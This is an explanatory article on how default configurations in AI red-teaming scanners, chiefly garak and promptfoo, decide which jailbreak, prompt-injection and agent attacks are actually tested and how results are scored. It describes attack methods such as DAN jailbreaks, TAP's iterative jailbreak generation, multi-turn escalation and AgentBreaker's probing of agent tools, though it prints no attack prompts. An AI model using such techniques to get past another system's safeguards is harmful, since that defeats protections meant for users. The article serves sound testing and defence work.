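# How default settings in open-source AI vulnerability scanners shape what gets tested

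## What is an AI vulnerability scanner, and what do its default settings decide?

An AI vulnerability scanner is a program that sends a prepared library of attacks to an AI model, or to an application that uses one, and scores the answers. An attack is usually text, such as a request the model ought to refuse or a question designed to draw out a false claim. The user names a target and starts the program, which reports which attacks succeeded and how often. The idea comes from network security. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their scanner to Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending out packets and analysing the responses. Many published attacks on language models existed only as research code that took a lot of work to run against other targets, and the researchers wanted non-experts to be able to check a model for specific weaknesses.

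Non-experts rarely know how to fill in several dozen settings, so the maintainers choose values in advance. The default configuration is the set of values that apply when the user specifies only the target. It determines which tests the scanner runs, which can be far fewer than it includes, and how strictly it grades the target's answers.

### The tools and who maintains them

NVIDIA and a community of contributors maintain garak, a free command-line tool whose name is short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. Release 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes, which are tests that each produce the attack prompts for one kind of failure.

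Promptfoo instead divides the work between plugins, which write harmful test inputs, and strategies, which change how those inputs reach the target. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes the goal as a framework that is useful "out of the box with minimal configuration". Users pick plugins one by one or choose a preset, which is a named bundle of tests. Promptfoo's *Getting started* advises anyone in doubt to stick with the preset named "Default".

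Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy the company. The deal had not yet closed, but Promptfoo's public code page now describes the tool as part of OpenAI and still open source. In *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, OpenAI (2026) told users in June that it was winding down its own evaluation product and recommended Promptfoo instead. So a developer of leading models now owns a scanner that people also use to test its competitors' models. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo put the number of developers active each month at 130,000, though some of them will be using it only for ordinary quality testing.

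Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside contributors build *PyRIT* (Python Risk Identification Tool), which includes a command-line scanner, a graphical interface, and a framework for programming custom attacks.

General evaluation suites are broader and can test mathematics or coding as well as safety. The British government's AI Security Institute created one such framework, *Inspect*. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes a companion library of community tests that the institute developed with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Another widely used suite, the LM Evaluation Harness, comes from the research group EleutherAI.

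### One test from start to finish

garak has a harmless probe that works well as an example, because all it does is ask an impossible question about air travel. The prompt lists about a dozen one-way flights between cities that go by letters (F to K, H to A and so on), tells the model that the list is complete, and asks whether a series of flights leads from city B to city E. None does. The reference page in garak's documentation gives the probe's goal as "trick the model into saying an impossible flight routing is possible".

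Garak's harness, which manages a run, loads the probe and looks up which detector goes with it. The probe builds its prompts, and a connector sends each one to the target and collects the answers, normally several per prompt, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

The detector then decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack, scoring it from 0.0 (no hit) to 1.0 (a hit). The flight probe uses a detector called DontStartYes, which checks mainly how the answer opens. It counts "Yes, the route is as follows" as a hit but not "No", and the probe's goal makes clear that "Yes" is the failure. garak's documentation describes both this detector and its sibling, DontStartNo, as doing the opposite of what they do, so the two descriptions have probably been swapped.

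An evaluator then compares each score with a threshold. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher is a hit.

Suppose the probe has collected 20 answers and three of them start with "yes". The report shows 17 of 20 outputs as OK, which is a pass rate of 85%, or an attack success rate of 15%. The sample output in garak's *Reading the results* contains a row with the same numbers for a different probe. Besides the summary, garak writes a full record of prompts, answers and scores, and a separate hit log with only the successful attacks.

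### What the default decides

Each step in that sequence used a value that someone had chosen, including which tests to run. The garak module that contains the flight question also has a probe that tries to make the model deny that a prime number is prime, and another that asks for a US senator who does not exist. Only the flight question is an active probe, meaning that its code marks it for inclusion in default scans. A model that readily invents senators can therefore get a perfect result from this module in a default scan.

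The default also sets how many prompts a probe sends. The same percentage can come from one prompt or five hundred, so readers need the prompt count to tell which. *Writing a Probe*, by garak's maintainers, warns contributors that a single prompt gives poor statistics and suggests thirty as a reasonable minimum.

Another setting is the number of times each prompt is sent to the target, which garak calls generations. If a flight prompt draws a wrong "yes" with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one wrong "yes" in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.2, that is 20% with one try, about 67% with five and about 89% with ten. The model is equally unreliable in all three cases, but a scan with one generation will usually miss the fault on that prompt.

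The choice of detector matters at least as much. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors catch only a single known issue and do not generalise to new ones, so garak also uses machine-learning classifiers to judge qualities such as toxicity. A probe can name one primary detector and several extended ones, but by default garak uses only the primary detector if the probe names one. On the flight question, a model that confidently lays out an impossible route may well pass if its answer doesn't start with "yes".

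The threshold has little effect on a detector that only checks an opening word, since such a detector rarely gives scores in the middle of the scale. It matters for a classifier with graded scores. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 turns every answer with a score of 0.6 from a hit into a pass, even though the text is the same.

Each probe and detector also has a language and a medium. The flight prompt is in English and its detector looks for English words, so the detector could miss a chatbot that affirms the impossible route with "Ja" unless somebody has set up translation. The medium can be text, images, audio, video or 3D, and a scan that sends only text doesn't test how a model handles images.

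Last, the tool has to combine the results. Suppose a user runs all three probes in the flight module and gets pass rates of 85%, 100% and 100%. The minimum is 85%, the mean 95% and the median 100%. Garak's configuration guide offers all three methods, among others, but advises against the averages because they hide a lot of information. Repeated attempts at the same prompt also have to be combined. A sample line in garak's reporting guide has a hit rate of 20% at one try and 100% at five, as would happen if every prompt produced exactly one hit in five attempts. The same model can look fairly robust or hopeless, depending on which figure the reader sees first. The general suites make such choices too. Under the default in LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring and metrics*, only the first repeat counts.

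garak can process the raw pass rate in two further ways before readers see a result. It can compare the rate with those of a reference set of models, so that a score is good or bad relative to other systems, as garak's *Calibration* explains. It can also reduce a whole run to one figure, which garak's own *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes as rough.

### Present in the tool, absent from the scan

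A test can be part of a scanner and still go unused, for several reasons. The simplest is that the maintainers have switched it off. The prime-number and senator probes are inactive in this way and run only if the user asks for them by name. garak's list of probes marks inactive ones with a sleeping symbol, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether a default scan runs them. garak's *Getting Started* states that a default scan runs "all the probes", while garak's *run.spec selection grammar* states that a run with no user selection defaults to all *active* probes. Someone who has read only *Getting Started* will think that a default scan includes the senator probes.

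Default settings can also replace a test with a shorter version. Garak has two versions of the flight question. The full version is off by default, and the one that runs has what the documentation describes as a "limited number of examples". The difference is easy to overlook because the topic still appears in garak's report, even though it was tested less thoroughly.

garak also assigns each probe a tier from 1 (most important) to 3, or 9 if the probe is unlisted. Its maintainers' principles say that probes that point to a security risk should generally rank higher. The flight probe is in tier 2, and its two relatives are in tier 3. The active flag alone decides whether a probe runs in the default scan, and tiers take effect when a user selects probes by tier. Selecting tier 1 leaves out the flight probe, whether or not it is active, while selecting tier 2 includes both tiers 1 and 2.

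Finally, a test may need something the user has not set up, such as an extra software package, a second model or an access key. The software company Red Hat offers a safety assessment that runs on garak, and one of its attacks uses separate models to translate prompts into other languages. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, an administrator whose cluster has no internet access must either download those models in advance or skip the attack and run only the others.

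### Which setting wins

The same setting can have a value in several places at once, so a scanner needs a rule for conflicts. garak looks for values in this order, and the first one it finds wins:

1. The command line, where the user types options for a single run.
2. A configuration file that the user names on the command line.
3. A site file, which sits in garak's configuration folder and applies to every run on that machine.
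4. The core file, which arrives with the software.
5. The code of each plugin. (In garak, "plugin" covers probes, detectors and most other components, a wider sense than promptfoo's.)

Command-line options also override a run's configuration file in other tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

If a user specifies only the target, the first level contains just the target's name and the second has no file. The third is normally empty too, unless a colleague or an IT department has put a site file on the machine. All other settings then come from the core file and the plugin code, both written by the maintainers. The core file overrides the plugin code where they differ. For example, a probe's code usually sets generations to 1, but the core file sets it to 5, so the scanner sends each prompt five times.

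The choices from the flight example fall between the two levels as follows.

| Choice | Setting in garak | Where the default value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which probes run | `active` | Probe code |
| How many prompts each sends | The probe's own list, with `soft_probe_prompt_cap` for probes that adjust their length | Probe code and core file |
| How often each prompt repeats | `generations` | Core file |
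| Which detector judges | `primary_detector`, `extended_detectors` | Probe code names them; core file decides whether the extended ones run |
| What score counts as a hit | `eval_threshold` | Core file |
| Language and medium | `lang`, `modality` | Probe code |
| How a group's results combine | `group_aggregation_function` | Core file |

The first row is a partial exception to the order of precedence. garak's maintainers list `active` among the fixed parameters, which they do not intend users to change through configuration. A user who wants to run the senators probe has to select it explicitly, and so has to know that it exists.

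Garak's maintainers mark the core file as "not to be overridden" in *config*, and package updates will overwrite any edits to it, according to the configuration guide. Updates also replace the probe code, so the same command may run a different scan after an upgrade even if the user hasn't changed any settings.

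## What does garak run when the user changes nothing?

The shortest useful garak command specifies only a target: the type of service, such as OpenAI or Hugging Face, and usually a particular model. According to the package page for release 0.18.0, garak then tries "all the active probes it knows" and grades the answers with the detectors that each probe recommends. The amount of testing depends on which probes are active and on a few values in the core file.

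### How garak selects probes

Garak internally converts an empty selection to the pattern `probes.*`, but despite the wildcard, this does not run every probe. Garak first turns the user's text into a list of selectors, as set out in its selection grammar. It then checks those selectors against each probe's active flag, tier and tags, as described in garak's *run.spec resolution*, and drops the inactive probes. A user who wants no probes has to write `none`.

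Naming a module, which is a group of related probes, likewise selects only its active probes. The `dan` module is named after "do anything now", a family of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. The module's reference page lists 19 probes, 3 of which are active. A user who types `probes.dan` to run the DAN tests gets the same three DAN probes as a user who specifies no probes.

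To request an inactive probe by name, the user has to include its module, as in `probes.dan.Dan_11_0`. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, garak's guide to a newer feature, states this rule most clearly. If a module has no active probes, the module name alone selects nothing. For example, the only probe in `agent_breaker`, a module that attacks AI agents that use tools, is inactive, so the user has to write `probes.agent_breaker.AgentBreaker`. garak records modules with no active probes separately from names it doesn't recognise, so it can distinguish them from typing errors.

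### Choosing tests with --spec

In the command-line reference of 16 October 2026 (version 0.17.2.pre1), garak's maintainers mark the three separate options for selecting probes, tags and prompt transformations as deprecated. They point users to a single option, `--spec`, which takes a comma-separated list of selectors with no spaces.

| What the user writes | What garak selects |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Every active probe |
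| `probes.dan` | The active probes in one module |
| `probes.dan.Dan_11_0` | One probe, active or not |
| `tag:owasp:llm01` | Probes with a tag that starts this way (here, prompt injection in the OWASP security project's list of risks) |
| `tier:2` | Probes in tiers 1 and 2 |
| `intent:S003` | Illegal behaviour as the thing to elicit, for probes that let the user choose |
| A minus sign before a selector | Everything else in the selection, without the matches |

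The reference gives `probes.dan,-probes.dan.DanInTheWild,tag:owasp:llm01` as an example. The first selector adds the three active probes in the `dan` module. The second removes DanInTheWild, which draws on a library of about 700 jailbreaks. The third keeps only probes tagged for prompt injection, and both remaining probes have that tag. So the command runs 2 of the module's 19 probes.

garak's selection grammar classes tags and tiers as filters. That suggests they narrow down the active probes and don't switch on any inactive ones, although the guides are less explicit about this than about modules. It makes a difference in practice, because one of the inactive DAN probes is in tier 1, and a user who asks for `tier:1` might well expect it to run. The safest course is to look first. The command that lists probes accepts the same selectors, and its detailed version shows each probe's tier.

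The intent selector is part of the context-aware feature, which the maintainers described as experimental and incomplete in July 2026. It separates the technique of an attack from the behaviour the attack tries to elicit, so that one role-play can test for both hate speech and stolen product keys. If the user names no intent, garak applies the whole Safety branch of its list of behaviours. This default covers less in a scan than it appears to, because it affects only probes that can take different intents, and the guide's example of one, a role-play about a grandmother, is inactive.

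### The values in the core file

Once garak has its list of probes, the core file settles how hard each one tries. garak's configuration guide reproduces the file.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generations | 5 | garak sends each prompt five times |
| Soft prompt cap | 256 | Probes that can adjust their length aim for no more than 256 prompts |
| Hit threshold | 0.5 | A detector score of 0.5 or more counts as a successful attack |
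| Extended detectors | Off | Only the primary detector grades the answers |
| Buffs | None | garak does not paraphrase, encode or translate a probe's prompts |
| System prompt | A placeholder | The target gets no real application instructions from garak |
| Random seed | Empty | Two scans of the same model can differ |
| Caution message | On | garak warns that the run might not be very thorough |

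The guide's copy of the file still has the old selection settings, so it predates `--spec`. The package page for 0.18.0 confirms the five generations, and the October command-line reference confirms that garak uses primary detectors and no buffs. To check the remaining settings, anyone with garak installed can run `garak --list_config`, which prints them without starting a scan.

A probe that reaches the cap sends 256 prompts five times each, which produces 1,280 answers for the primary detector to grade. A probe with 30 prompts, the minimum that the maintainers suggest to contributors, produces 150. The project's front page in December 2024 gave the default as 10 generations per prompt, so older scans may have produced twice as many answers, or 2,560 for a probe at the cap. Both that page and the current one show a sample result of 840/840, which represents 84 prompts at ten generations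 but 168 at five. A reader comparing an old report with a new one therefore needs to know the setting used for each.

The generations setting and the prompt cap interact in attacks that unfold over several turns. In garak's base class for such probes, the generations setting determines how many times the target answers each message, and the probe writes a follow-up to every distinct answer. If all five answers differ and each gets one follow-up, one opening message leads to 5 messages in the second turn, 25 in the third and 125 in the fourth. The total is then 156, and the fifth turn would add 625. But garak stops the probe once the total reaches the number of opening messages times the prompt cap, which here is 256. The base class allows up to ten turns, but in this worst case the probe stops partway through the fifth. Lowering the generations setting would let it go deeper. A target that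 keeps giving the same refusal produces few branches, so the limit mainly affects probes of targets with varied answers.

Running only the primary detectors also affects probes unevenly, even within one module. The active DanInTheWild probe counts any answer without a recognisable refusal as a hit. The other two active DAN probes use a detector specific to DAN attacks and list the refusal check only as an extended detector. Under the default settings, an answer that neither refuses nor contains what the DAN detector looks for is therefore a hit on the first probe and a pass on the other two. The configuration guide describes primary detectors alone as fast and the extended ones as thorough.

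A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an application gives a model before the user's first message. By default, garak sends "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt" if the target supports chat and the probe doesn't supply its own system prompt. This matters little when the target is a finished application that adds its own instructions. But a developer who scans the bare model tests it without the instructions that the eventual product will give it.

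When a user adds a paraphrasing buff, garak by default sends only the transformed version of each prompt. A separate setting makes it send the originals too. The core file also limits the `encoding` module, which disguises text in encodings such as Base64, to the set of hidden texts named "default".

The caution message shows that the maintainers do not consider a default run exhaustive. garak also includes a lighter ready-made configuration, `fast`, which runs a selection of light probes.

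### What stays switched off

Some inactive probes are longer versions of tests that do run. In the DAN module, the inactive DanInTheWildFull sends the whole library of about 700 known jailbreaks, while the active DanInTheWild sends a subset. At the default cap of 256 prompts, the subset is a little over a third of the library. With five generations per prompt, the full version would need about 3,500 answers, compared with 1,280 for the subset. Both probes are in tier 1. A user can also raise the prompt cap to send more of the library without selecting DanInTheWildFull.

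The `promptinject` module repeats the same arrangement three times, with three short probes that are active and three inactive ones with "Full" in their names. These probes test for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips a command into material that the model is supposed to process. In a typical case, the model has to extract keywords from a text, but the text contains a command to print something else. garak includes only part of the research framework behind these attacks, and it runs only a selection from that part by default because running all of it would take thousands of requests.

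These probes have changed names, so a command in garak's user guide that was meant to run the long versions should now run the short ones. The command comes from *Prompt injection*, a walkthrough written when the plain names belonged to the long versions and the short ones had "Mini" in their names. The plain names now belong to the short versions. The current release still accepts the command's options, though it marks one as deprecated. The walkthrough also explains the inactive flag better than any other page. It says the long versions are off because they take a long time or many paid requests. In the walkthrough's own run, the short versions took about nine minutes to get 1,000 answers from GPT-2, a small and very old model, on what the guide calls an ancient laptop.

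#### Live attacks and their stored versions

Some of the inactive probes generate new attacks during the scan. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), one language model writes candidate jailbreaks and a second discards those that seem unlikely to work. The rest go to the target. The second model then ranks the target's answers by how close they came to a successful jailbreak, and the first writes variations on the most promising prompts. garak's settings allow up to ten rounds, with four variations on each surviving prompt. A related method, PAIR, runs on the same code with different settings.

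Both are inactive. A default scan instead runs TAPCached, which replays a stored file of prompts from earlier TAP runs and needs neither of the extra models. The attack's goal is the same, but the most important part of the method is missing because stored prompts can't adapt to the current target's output. The module's page reproduces the abstract of the original TAP research, which reports successful jailbreaks for more than 80% of prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Those models are now several generations old. The figure also describes the live attack, so it doesn't measure the strength of the test in a default scan.

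AutoDAN follows the same pattern. The live version generates jailbreaks over up to 25 steps, keeping the best candidates and recombining and altering others. It requires an OpenAI API key. The default version uses precomputed prompts for speed. In both modules, garak places the live and stored versions in tier 2, so the maintainers' importance ranking doesn't explain why only the stored version runs by default.

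#### Old jailbreaks, other media and agents

Fourteen of the 16 inactive DAN probes are single jailbreaks in tier 9, which garak uses for duplicated, deprecated, unstable or non-adversarial tests. They include versions 6.0 to 11.0 of the DAN prompt and two prompts written specifically for GPT-3.5. Leaving them out probably narrows a default scan less than one might expect from their number, because one of the three active probes tries combinations of parts of the DAN 11.0 prompt, and the stored library covers many other jailbreaks of this kind.

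Text prompts cannot as easily make up for the missing image and audio tests. FigStep puts part of a harmful request into an image of text to attack models that can read pictures. Both its full version and its short one, which garak's reference page describes as "tiny", are inactive by default. The audio probe, which gives a model spoken instructions, is also inactive and needs an extra software package to run. Even with these probes turned on, garak assesses only the text in a model's answers, and no setting changes that.

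AgentBreaker, which tests tool-using agents, is perhaps the inactive probe that matters most to people who build on language models today. Agents can run code or read files, so a successful attack can do more than produce bad text. The probe reads a description of the agent and its tools, or asks the agent for one. A separate red-team model then looks for a weakness in each tool, writes an attack, checks whether it worked and revises it after a failure, up to five times per tool by default. garak places the probe in tier 3, for tests that depend heavily on context. A default scan of an agent runs the general text attacks without this analysis of its tools.

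#### When no one has set the flag

An inactive flag may not reflect anyone's decision to leave a test out. All probes inherit their starting values from a base class, and garak's documentation gives two different values for the active flag there. The guide for probe authors shows it as on, while the reference page for the base class, which presents the attributes of the code itself, shows it as off, with tier 9. The reference page is the better evidence, and if it is correct, a new probe stays out of default scans until its author or a maintainer turns the flag on. The guide's sample probe explicitly sets the flag to off, so a contributor who copies it would get the same result. Contributors are asked to consider "Should this probe be part of default scans?", but an inactive flag alone doesn't show that anyone did.

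### How the documentation describes the default

In December 2024, the project's front page said garak would try "all the probes it knows" and didn't mention inactive ones. The current package page adds the word "active" and points readers to the marks in the list of probes, but the Getting Started page still has the old wording.

Readers of the package page learn that a default scan leaves out some probes, and how to find them. The page also shows how to select a single probe by name, but it doesn't mention that this works for inactive probes too, so a reader could take the symbol marking a probe as inactive to mean that it is broken or withdrawn.

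Garak's default scan leaves out some probes, but a reader of its Getting Started page would conclude that it is the most complete scan available, because the page presents the selection options as a way to "limit the probes to run". One of the page's own sample commands tests GPT-2 against the DAN 11.0 jailbreak by naming `probes.dan.Dan_11_0`, which is inactive and therefore not part of the default scan. A user who runs the default scan believing that it includes everything might later report that a model withstood DAN 11.0, when garak never sent that prompt in its original form. That mistake is fairly small, because the active probe for the same jailbreak tries pieces of it in various combinations. A user who made the same assumption about FigStep or AgentBreaker would have no test results to support the claim.

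The Getting Started page explains how to list the probes, but readers would have to work out for themselves what the sleeping symbols in the list mean.

The meaning of "all" is also inconsistent elsewhere. The older core file sets the probes to run to `all`, which must mean all active probes, since a default scan runs active probes. NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes*, part of the documentation for a platform that includes garak, defines the same value as "every probe in the garak library".

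None of these descriptions gives the share of the library that a default scan uses. In the three modules for DAN attacks, prompt injection and TAP, 7 of 28 probes are active by default. That share can't be generalized to the whole tool, because modules with long and live versions have more probes switched off. The package page gives only a total for the whole library, so finding the overall share requires running the list command and counting the inactive probes.

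## What do promptfoo, PyRIT and general evaluation suites run by default?

Most garak probes send prompts that people wrote or collected in advance. In promptfoo, a language model writes most of the prompts during the run, working from a description of the application. The defaults therefore govern what kinds of attack this model writes, how many of each, and which strategies then rework them. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists these values for settings that the user leaves out:

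| Setting | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Plugins | The preset `default` |
| Tests per plugin | 5 |
| Strategies | `basic`, `jailbreak:meta`, `jailbreak:composite` |
| Language | English |
| Purpose of the application | promptfoo infers it from the application's prompt |
| Model that writes the attacks | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Contexts, such as different user roles | None |
| Compliance frameworks in the report | All that promptfoo supports |

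The five tests per plugin are five different prompts, whereas garak's five generations repeat the same one.

The last row is easy to misread because promptfoo's reporting default is broader than its testing default. The tool links its plugins to outside standards, such as the OWASP lists of security risks, and its report covers every supported standard unless the user narrows the selection. A standard can presumably appear in a report even if the scan ran only some of the relevant plugins.

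### What the Default preset contains

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins: 58 for security and access control, 42 for compliance and law, 30 for trust and safety, 14 for brand protection, 11 that draw on research datasets, and 2 custom ones. It includes the "Promptfoo Recommended" preset but doesn't list the plugins in it. To see exactly which ones it contains, users can run `promptfoo redteam plugins --default`, which shows only the default plugins, according to Promptfoo's *Command line*.

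There is one published list, in Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*. It has eleven entries:

- `contracts`: the model makes commitments on a company's behalf
- `excessive-agency`: it takes too much initiative
- `hallucination`: it makes things up
- `harmful`: a bundle of harmful-content tests
- `imitation`: it impersonates a person, brand or organisation
- `hijacking`: users divert it to unrelated tasks
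- `jailbreak`
- `overreliance`: it accepts a user's false assumption
- `pii`: a bundle of tests for leaks of personal data
- `politics`: it states political opinions
- `prompt-injection`

This list is probably out of date. Neither `jailbreak` nor `prompt-injection` is in the current table of plugins, and promptfoo now treats jailbreaks as strategies. The guide also contradicts itself by first including tests for recommending a competitor's product in the default run and then describing them as optional.

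The list still gives a rough idea of the preset's size. A 2025 example configuration, *promptfooconfig.yaml* on the code-hosting site DagsHub, splits `harmful` into 23 plugins and `pii` into four. Adding the seven other entries that are still plugins gives 34, a little over a fifth of today's library.

If the preset still looks like this, it leaves out most of the tests for attacks on an application's components. It lacks plugins that check whether one user can reach another's records, whether an attacker can insert commands into a database query, and whether planted documents or memories can steer the model. The introduction to the guide with the default list mentions several of these attacks as covered by the tool, but none of them is among the eleven default entries. The preset also omits all 15 plugins for coding agents and the 52 for specific industries, such as finance, telecoms and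 medicine. The industry plugins alone make up a third of the library.

How much this matters depends on the target. A bare model has no database to attack, and Promptfoo's guide advises against running the security and access-control tests on one. For applications that look up documents or act as agents, Promptfoo recommends 14 entries in the same guide. Only three (`pii`, `excessive-agency` and `hijacking`) are also on the older default list, so developers of these applications who keep the preset could miss most of what Promptfoo recommends.

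Promptfoo gives people and AI coding agents opposite advice about the `default` preset. In the quickstart, it advises people who are unsure to stick with the preset. In its setup instructions for coding agents, it advises against using `default` for a first scan unless the user explicitly wants a broad run. The first example under "Common Mistakes" is a configuration with only `default`. Promptfoo recommends that agents instead pick two to five plugins that match the application's real risks and check that the generated tests make sense before adding more.

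The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different ways of setting up a scan. A coding agent can read the application's source code and see, for instance, that requests contain customer numbers, which is a reason to test whether one customer can access another's records. A person filling in a web form may not know where to begin, so a broad preset gives them a starting point. Still, the same application could get several hundred general tests or a few dozen specific ones, depending on whether an agent or a person sets up the scan.

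### Rules that only the user can write

No preset can test whether an application follows its owner's rules. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* gives the example of a shop whose assistant must not offer refunds outside store policy. Another shop may let its assistant make exceptions, perhaps when a manager has approved a code. The same answer, "I've refunded your order", would then be correct there but a failure in the first shop.

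promptfoo has a plugin for such rules, called `policy`, but it has nothing to test until the user supplies the text. Each rule runs as its own plugin and gets its own result. Promptfoo recommends that users always add custom policies, so by the company's own standard an untouched scan is incomplete. The web interface can suggest rules based on a definition of the application, although the user has to write that definition and judge whether the suggestions are right.

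The description of the application's purpose has a wider effect, because promptfoo uses it both to write the attacks and to grade the answers. For example, a health assistant that reads out a prescription is leaking private data if a stranger asked for it, but not if the patient did. By default, promptfoo infers the purpose from the application's prompt. If the target is a live web address and the configuration contains no prompt, promptfoo tells the user to supply a description.

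Promptfoo calls this description "the single most important part of your configuration" and says vague ones cause most false alarms. Two people who keep the defaults for every other setting can therefore run quite different tests if one writes only "customer service bot" and the other writes a paragraph about which users may see what information.

An application may behave well toward ordinary customers but badly toward someone who claims to be an administrator. Promptfoo tests these roles as separate contexts only after the tester has defined them.

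### Default attack strategies

The first of the three default strategies, `basic`, keeps the plugins' original prompts in the scan. The other two try to get past a refusal. `jailbreak:meta` builds up a list of attack types and uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. `jailbreak:composite` chains several jailbreak techniques from research papers.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* classes both as dynamic, meaning that an attacker model refines the prompt over several attempts until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In this respect, promptfoo's default is more demanding than garak's, which replays stored prompts from earlier attack runs.

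Both default jailbreaks are single-turn, however. They don't hold a conversation in which the attacker starts with innocent questions and gradually asks for more. promptfoo has several strategies that do, including one called Hydra, which the company shipped in November 2025, according to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*. Promptfoo's advice about which strategies to use varies a good deal from guide to guide:

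| Where | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default values | `jailbreak:meta`, `jailbreak:composite` | None |
| Strategy guide | `jailbreak:meta` | Hydra |
| Best-practice guide | `jailbreak`, `jailbreak:tree`, `jailbreak:composite` | Crescendo and GOAT, if the target keeps track of a conversation |
| Instructions for coding agents | `jailbreak:meta` | Hydra instead, if the target keeps track of a conversation |

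Of the four, only the default has no multi-turn attack under any circumstances. Promptfoo estimates that multi-turn methods routinely add 70–90% more successful attacks. The company doesn't describe an experiment behind the number, so it is best read as a vendor's impression, but a gap near that size would make this the default's most consequential omission. Multi-turn attacks are hard to include by default because most need a target that remembers the conversation, and some targets may not. Hydra gets around this by resending the whole transcript each time.

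### How many tests a scan contains

The example configuration on DagsHub includes a formula for the size of a scan:

total tests = tests per plugin × number of plugins × (1 + number of strategies)

With 5 tests per plugin, 10 plugins and 2 strategies, promptfoo produces 5 × 10 × (1 + 2) = 150 prompts. The plugins generate 50 prompts, and each strategy adds its own version of all 50. The "1" in the formula stands for the original 50, which promptfoo also keeps, according to Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy*.

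The default settings list three strategies, but one of them, `basic`, stands for the original tests, which the formula has already counted, so the right number to enter is 2. Someone who enters 3 will expect 200 tests but get 150. Turning `basic` off removes the originals and leaves 100.

The formula comes from a 2025 file but still matches how promptfoo builds a scan for simple configurations. With the estimated 34 plugins in the preset, it gives 5 × 34 × 3 = 510 tests. According to Promptfoo's quickstart, users should expect "several hundred", which is mild evidence that the older list of default plugins is roughly accurate.

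promptfoo generates a set of tests for each combination of language and context, so the ten-plugin scan would have about 450 tests in three languages, and about 900 if it also covered two user roles. Users can reduce the number by restricting a strategy to certain plugins or setting a lower test count for some plugins. promptfoo also drops any reworked prompts that exceed a set limit on message length.

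Promptfoo's language setting probably deserves more attention than it gets. The default is English only, although Promptfoo notes that models often have weaker protections in languages with little training data and suggests Bengali, Swahili or Javanese.

Promptfoo's total is the number of test cases. The target can receive far more messages than that, because a dynamic strategy may try many prompts within a single test case. This makes promptfoo's totals hard to compare with garak's, which count one answer per message.

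Running the same scan again doesn't necessarily produce new attacks. promptfoo saves the generated tests in a file and generates new ones only when it detects a change or the user adds the `--force` option. Reusing tests is useful for checking whether a fix worked. But repeating an unchanged scan every week doesn't amount to 52 independent searches a year, even if the dynamic strategies vary their prompts.

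### What depends on Promptfoo's servers

promptfoo runs on the user's own machine, but much of the attack writing happens elsewhere. In the table of plugins, 115 of the 157 carry a symbol for remote inference, which means that the free edition relies on Promptfoo's servers for them. They include every plugin in the `harmful` bundle as that 2025 file lists it. Both default jailbreak strategies have the same mark.

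The service a given user's scan will use is harder to establish, because Promptfoo's configuration guide gives two accounts. In one, promptfoo writes and grades the attacks with the user's own OpenAI key, and uses the company's servers only if there is no key. In the other, the remote service writes the attacks by default. Promptfoo favors remote generation for users who have logged in to its cloud product. So having a key or an account may change which service writes the attacks, even if the configuration file is the same.

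An organisation that doesn't want to send descriptions of its internal systems to an outside company can switch off the remote service with the environment variable `PROMPTFOO_DISABLE_REDTEAM_REMOTE_GENERATION`. Promptfoo says the tool then falls back on local generation, and warns that the quality is "generally low for most models". But it also says in its plugin guide that some plugins, including the harmful-content ones, must use the remote service.

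If the stricter account is right, switching the service off would cut the default scan from an estimated 510 tests to 50. Of the estimated 34 plugins in the preset, 24 depend on remote inference, which leaves ten: the four for personal data, plus `contracts`, `excessive-agency`, `hallucination`, `imitation`, `overreliance` and `politics`. The scan would also lose the two jailbreak strategies, leaving only the five original prompts for each plugin. None of the 50 tests would come from the harmful-content plugins. This is the worst case, and local generation may well save part of the scan. Before relying on such a scan, a user can check the file of generated tests to see which plugins contributed to it.

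Some strategies, including the plain `jailbreak` strategy and the multi-turn Crescendo, work without the remote service. Users who need to stay offline can select these by name. Users can also choose a different model to write the attacks, but Promptfoo recommends staying with OpenAI and warns that some providers, such as Anthropic, may close accounts that generate harmful test cases.

### PyRIT and Microsoft's hosted agent

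PyRIT is a programming framework, so it has no default run. The programmer chooses the target, the harmful behaviour to aim for, the attack and the method for scoring the answers.

In versions of PyRIT from around the start of 2026, the command-line scanner required the user to name a scenario, which is a packaged combination of attack techniques and harmful requests. Each scenario then supplied default techniques and a default dataset chosen by the maintainers. A user who specified only a target therefore didn't get a partial scan that could be mistaken for a full one.

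Microsoft also offers PyRIT's attacks through its AI Red Teaming Agent, part of its cloud platform for building AI applications. This product does have a default scan. In the 2025 preview, if the user named only the target, the scan used 40 attack prompts, ten in each of four categories (violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness). The agent sent them as plain requests, and disguised or rephrased them only if the user selected PyRIT techniques for doing so.

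The default scan in a product built on PyRIT used almost none of the features that distinguish PyRIT from a list of harmful questions. Its forty plain requests can show whether a model refuses when asked directly, which is worth knowing first, but they don't test its resistance to jailbreaks. Microsoft develops both products quickly, so current versions may have different default values.

### Suites where the user names the tests

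The LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect, the two general evaluation frameworks, have no default selection of tests. Users name the tests they want, which both frameworks call tasks. In the Harness, a command that names a model but no task produces an error.

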